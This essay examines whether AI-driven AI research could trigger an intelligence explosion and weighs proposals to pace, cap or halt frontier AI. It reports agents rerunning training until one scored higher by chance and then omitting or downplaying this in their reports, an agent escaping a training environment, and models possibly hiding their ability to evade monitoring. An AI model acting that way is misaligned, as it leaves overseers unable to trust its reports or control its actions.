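Suppose AI systems do all AI research and run on a fixed number of chips. Let their *efficiency* be how much research they do per chip. Better software raises efficiency, which speeds up the search for better software, but good ideas become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the *returns to research*, r, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

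To double efficiency once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems doing it work twice as fast. From one doubling to the next, the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

The critical value is r = 1, where the factor is 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12 months.

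| Returns (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | Fades |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Speeds up |

When r is 2, the doubling times add up to only 41 months, however many doublings there are. On paper, efficiency becomes infinite by then, so in practice something else would have to stop the growth. When r is 0.5, progress never stops, but it is only linear. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Even when r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the AI systems speed up faster than the problems get harder.

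### When computing power runs short

The equation assumes that twice as much AI labour produces twice as much research. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and if chips are limited, some of the extra labour may be wasted. If doubling the labour speeds up research by only 41%, the critical value of r rises from 1 to 2. If research can go no faster than the experiments allow, extra labour doesn't help at all, and growth slows for any value of r.

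There is little evidence on how easily research labour can replace computing power. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, cites one earlier study whose answer changes with how computing power is counted. Labour can replace it fairly easily if all the computing power used for research counts, but not at all if only experiments on the scale of the largest models count. So the answer depends a lot on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments.

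A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily return growth to its old rate. Suppose r is 0.5 and companies double their chips every year. If research effort grew only with the number of chips, efficiency would double every two years. If research effort also grows with efficiency, because AI does the research, efficiency eventually doubles every year. Feedback too weak to cause an explosion can still double the pace of progress, and the new curve is still exponential. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace.

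### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers, which it calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Its growth equation is

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 – β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and a higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly.

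Earlier models treated research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability, in this model, is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

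The model also gives a ceiling for research output when AI does a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited:

ceiling = (output of people alone) / (1 – α)^(1/(1 – σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If no such substitution is possible (σ = 0), automating 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. That value comes from a model of the wider economy, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

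Tadepalli then estimates both returns from recent data. Each year, efficiency on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. Subtracting the part of the trend that came from more computing power gives capability returns of 3.45.

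Both figures are above 1, though efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a 49% probability, because the data are too weak and too old. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined.

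The figure of 1.07 depends heavily on the data and assumptions behind it. It averages four estimates of efficiency progress. Using only the highest would give returns of about 1.4, and using only the lowest would give 0.1. If experiments count as a research input alongside staff, the returns fall to 0.8, below the critical value.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of the returns to software research. The last column shows the result of applying the simple equation above to each estimate, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and r stays constant.

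| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 20.6 |
| Tadepalli's efficiency estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

Exponential growth would take ten years. An "explosion" at Tadepalli's central estimate would reach the same point less than two years sooner, and its first few doublings would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. The difference would be unmistakable at the estimate for language models.

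The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, and a shortage of the latter could stop an explosion. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, and it treats an AI with better research judgment than any human only as a more efficient AI. Full automation or superhuman judgment could make an explosion more likely than the model implies.

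### What AI contributes to AI research now

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how the estimate was made. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

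This rise can't continue exponentially, because another six months at the same rate would put Claude in charge of at least 676% of the work, and its share can't exceed 100%.

Epoch AI's October 2026 results look much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a way to improve an already trained model. Researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

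Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then played this down or left it out of their reports. Two newer models had apparently memorised the human method from their training data but still didn't match its results, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

Epoch set a high bar by comparing the agents with a human project that had worked well enough to publish. Most researchers given the same task and processor time might also have failed. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the overall finding. In it, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

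These findings are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Much of a company's research time goes into writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and an AI can lead much of that work without producing an important idea. People then give more of their attention to the parts it can't do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Even if AI had fully automated 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula would limit the gain in output to between 1.4-fold (if σ is 0) and 2.2-fold (if σ is 0.61).

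METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

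A doubling of the pace doesn't show that returns are above 1, because feedback also doubled the pace in the earlier example with growing chip stocks, where r was only 0.5. Evidence for an explosion would be a pace that kept rising without faster growth in chips or staff, and a single doubling is too short a record to show that.

### The case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such acceleration could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the target is the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks this is such an extraordinary claim that its defenders need very strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

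- Ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program can run faster but the rest can't, the program can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits stop growth. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
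- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the equation already allows for it. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, transistor counts doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, for a total of about 21 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Ideas had become much harder to find, but the returns were still roughly five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of research effort. If chips had been able to do that research themselves, progress would have accelerated sharply until something else limited it.

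Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. Tadepalli's formula gives Thorstad's tenfold limit when σ is 0, but with a σ of 0.61 the same bottleneck allows a 370-fold gain. The objection could therefore be decisive or fairly minor, depending on the value of σ, which nobody has measured.

The last reason depends on the choice of unit, since a steady rise in chess ratings is also exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad fairly asks what it would mean for computers to be 33 million times more intelligent than fifty years ago, as transistor counts would suggest. But the feedback loop only requires that better AI gets more research done, so it doesn't depend on having a unit of intelligence.

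Thorstad's best argument is that high returns at one moment don't show that returns will stay high. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a modest increase in intelligence leads to at least as large an increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when computing was new and its easiest discoveries were still available. The same objection applies to METR's doubled pace and to any estimate of r from recent years. Growth can look explosive for a long time and then slow, as world population growth did. In a well-known model from 1960, population became infinite in 2026.

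Thorstad's argument is mainly about whether AI will improve many thousandfold. Feedback that faded after three or four doublings would fall short of a singularity but still give overseers very little time. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects weaker systems must explain how they could cause a catastrophe. That is a fair demand, but citing growth rates can't satisfy it, because it concerns what an AI can do at a given level of capability.

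### Chain reactions

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to show how a smooth change can have a sudden effect. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each neutron leads to an average of k new ones, a thousand neutrons become 1,000 × kⁿ after n generations. After a thousand generations, practically none are left if k is 0.99, but there are about 21 million if k is 1.01. Engineers can raise k from 0.99 to 1.01 by adding a little more uranium, without anything unusual happening to any single neutron.

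The returns to AI research, r, also have a critical value of 1, but crossing it has a much slower effect than in a nuclear chain reaction. A thousand generations of neutrons pass in a fraction of a second, while even one doubling of efficiency takes months. In the simple equation, ten doublings take 11.8 years if r is 0.95 and 8.7 years if it is 1.05. Feedback would resemble a chain reaction only if r were well above 1.

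Fission also gives some reason for hope, because physicists can see the critical point coming. Below that point, each starting neutron produces a chain that averages 1/(1 – k) neutrons, including itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Physicists who keep measuring as they add uranium can therefore stop before they reach the threshold. They know from theory what to measure and where the threshold is. Nobody has such a theory for the level at which an AI could escape correction.

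### Chimpanzee and human brains

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare people with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but have much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only people have been to the moon. The comparison shows that modest, continuous changes in a brain can lead to an enormous difference in what a species achieves. This is evidence that a smooth rise in ability does not guarantee a smooth rise in power.

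The comparison between chimpanzee and human brains shows much less about when a similar jump might happen in AI. By the supplement's figures, some of them unofficial, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, which is like multiplying by the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size five or six times. The models became far more useful, but size alone didn't make them surpass humans, so we can't use that ratio to predict the next jump.

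Brain size may not have been the decisive change in people either. Humans had brains about as large as ours for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket, and in that time they accumulated knowledge and passed it on. If language and shared knowledge made the difference, AI may not have the same jump ahead of it, because language models learn from human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility. They say they don't know what the human threshold was, and suggest that AI may instead lack something people have always had, such as good long-term memory.

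Supplying one missing ability could matter much more than the change in an AI's average performance suggests. Suppose a plan requires five skills, and an AI has a 95% chance of success at four of them but only 5% at the fifth. If developers raise the fifth to 95%, the AI's average rises from 77% to 95%, but its chance of completing the whole plan rises from 4% to 77%.

This is a reason to expect some surprises, but not any particular one. AI developers, unlike evolution, look for the weakest skill and work on it, so they may improve it in several visible steps, as Christiano argued.

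### Where danger begins

Even when a developer defines a threshold in advance, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to private data agreed with the company that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Extending a trend is therefore unlikely to locate thresholds that no one has defined.

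A well-fitted curve of time horizons might correctly predict when AI will complete month-long software projects, but it doesn't show at what horizon an AI would become dangerous.

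## Rules that limit the gap and rules that limit the speed

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, but governments and companies can still limit how fast it improves, how far it gets ahead of people, or how capable it becomes in absolute terms. By the end of 2026, researchers and company heads had proposed rules of all three kinds.

The earlier model of gap and speed shows how the rules differ. If a rule holds AI to 20 points a month while its overseers gain 10, AI reaches the danger point of 1800 after 40 months with a gap of 400. If the rule instead forbids AI from getting more than 200 points ahead, it can't reach 1800 until month 60, when the overseers reach 1600. A rule that caps AI at 1700 keeps it from reaching 1800 at all. In the long run, the gap limit is also a speed limit, because an AI that is already 200 points ahead can improve only as fast as its overseers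 do.

### Limiting the rate

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

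Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working at the companies, a pacing rule for the most advanced AI, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

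Such a wait slows research most when AI does most of the work. In the earlier example of feedback with returns of 2, the first ten doublings of efficiency take about 40 months, and the next ten take little more than a month. If each doubling required a new model, and a company needed each model to build the next, a 90-day wait before using each one would make the second ten doublings take at least two and a half years. The wait slows research much less while people do most of the work, because they can carry on with older models. If a new model would double the speed of research, a company that waits 90 days to use it loses only 45 days' worth of research at the new speed.

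The wait limits how often one model can help build the next, but not how much better each model is than the last. A company could respond by making each improvement larger. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and somebody would have to check that companies were waiting.

Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access to do the checking. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows one difficulty with this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said the removals were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible aim for a company that wants slower progress, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's word. Anthropic has also begun to publish some figures of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of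 AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

If the gap thesis is true, a speed limit postpones the critical try without making it much easier to pass. It would help mainly if governments used the extra time to agree on a stricter rule. If the gap thesis is false and oversight improves with time, every delay helps directly. Overseers who gain 10 points a month would gain 30 points from an extra three months.

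### Limiting the gap

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people." AI companies would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

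Altman and Brockman's reasoning is close to the gap thesis. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." In one respect this goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares, who mainly fear a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

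The proposal lacks most of what a rule needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. The only guidance is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That describes the text fairly, though OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, to its competitive disadvantage, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment.

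If the gap thesis is true, this kind of rule restricts the right thing, but it doesn't remove the critical try. A company would still have to use evidence from AIs below a threshold to show that its safeguards will work above it. If regulators set the threshold too high or accept a mistaken demonstration, a company could follow the rule and still lose control.

If the gap thesis is false, the thresholds could still be useful checkpoints, because they would keep a company from putting off safety work indefinitely. But a company could meet each one quickly, and courts, governments and the public might then have too little time to adapt, even if the company's own staff could monitor every model.

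### Perplexity as a limit

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that AI companies should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The model works through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

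perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They call this log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. They also call it pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training.

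OpenAI measures its models' perplexity on the company's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, to about 2.1 for the model that produced the mathematics results.

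Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. METR's Cotra considers it a natural basis for limits. But nobody can say what a given score means for safety. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but it might be far above or below the score at which systems become dangerous.

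Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out these objections.

Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the time horizons of OpenAI's models grew from minutes to hours.

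Companies could also easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so one such token in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable the model is.

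Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could make AI more alien without stopping it from becoming more capable.

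Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public models overall. By that estimate, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

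Altman and Brockman want to limit the gap, but a limit on perplexity alone would limit only the speed. AI would keep getting further ahead of people, at perhaps half the present rate. Perplexity also measures only the AI, so a limit "relative to people" would need some measure of what people can oversee. Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to the gap thesis, but it may be the hardest to measure, since a model that could evade monitoring might also hide that ability from its testers.

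### Stopping at a level

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global halt. Their book proposes putting large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and banning the publication of research into more efficient AI methods.

A halt is the only one of these rules that avoids the critical try if the gap thesis is true, and it does so only for as long as it lasts. If the thesis is false, a halt gives up a great deal, including the near-human systems that gradualists want to study and use for safety research. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI could bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a good objection to one country stopping alone, but it applies to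 a global halt only if some state could secretly break it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it can without arguing for it.

Governments would probably enforce a halt by controlling computing power, which is easier for outsiders to check than a company's perplexity scores because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. Existing rules also use computing power, such as California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, and many used far less. A rule based only on each model's training would miss them, although Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important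 resource for AI research.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only small ones. A reply points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes looser over time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. Eight of the best chips of 2024 would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about one year. A halt based on chips would therefore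 also have to slow research. Even that may not be enough, because Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, which a ban on publishing new methods might not cover.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from some of the rules. A large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small one, and a shared cap would prevent a rival from overtaking the leaders with a much more capable model.

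Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and says companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. The 60-to-90-day wait would also restrict whoever has the strongest model first, giving competitors time to catch up.

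In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should regulate itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection is an argument for having outsiders write and enforce the rules, and it doesn't count against slowing down.

Karpf's objection applies more to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's, because OpenAI's relies on agreement among the companies and doesn't say who would enforce it. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree on a method. Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind, but without enforcement, a company that ignored the limit could still get ahead of those that followed it.
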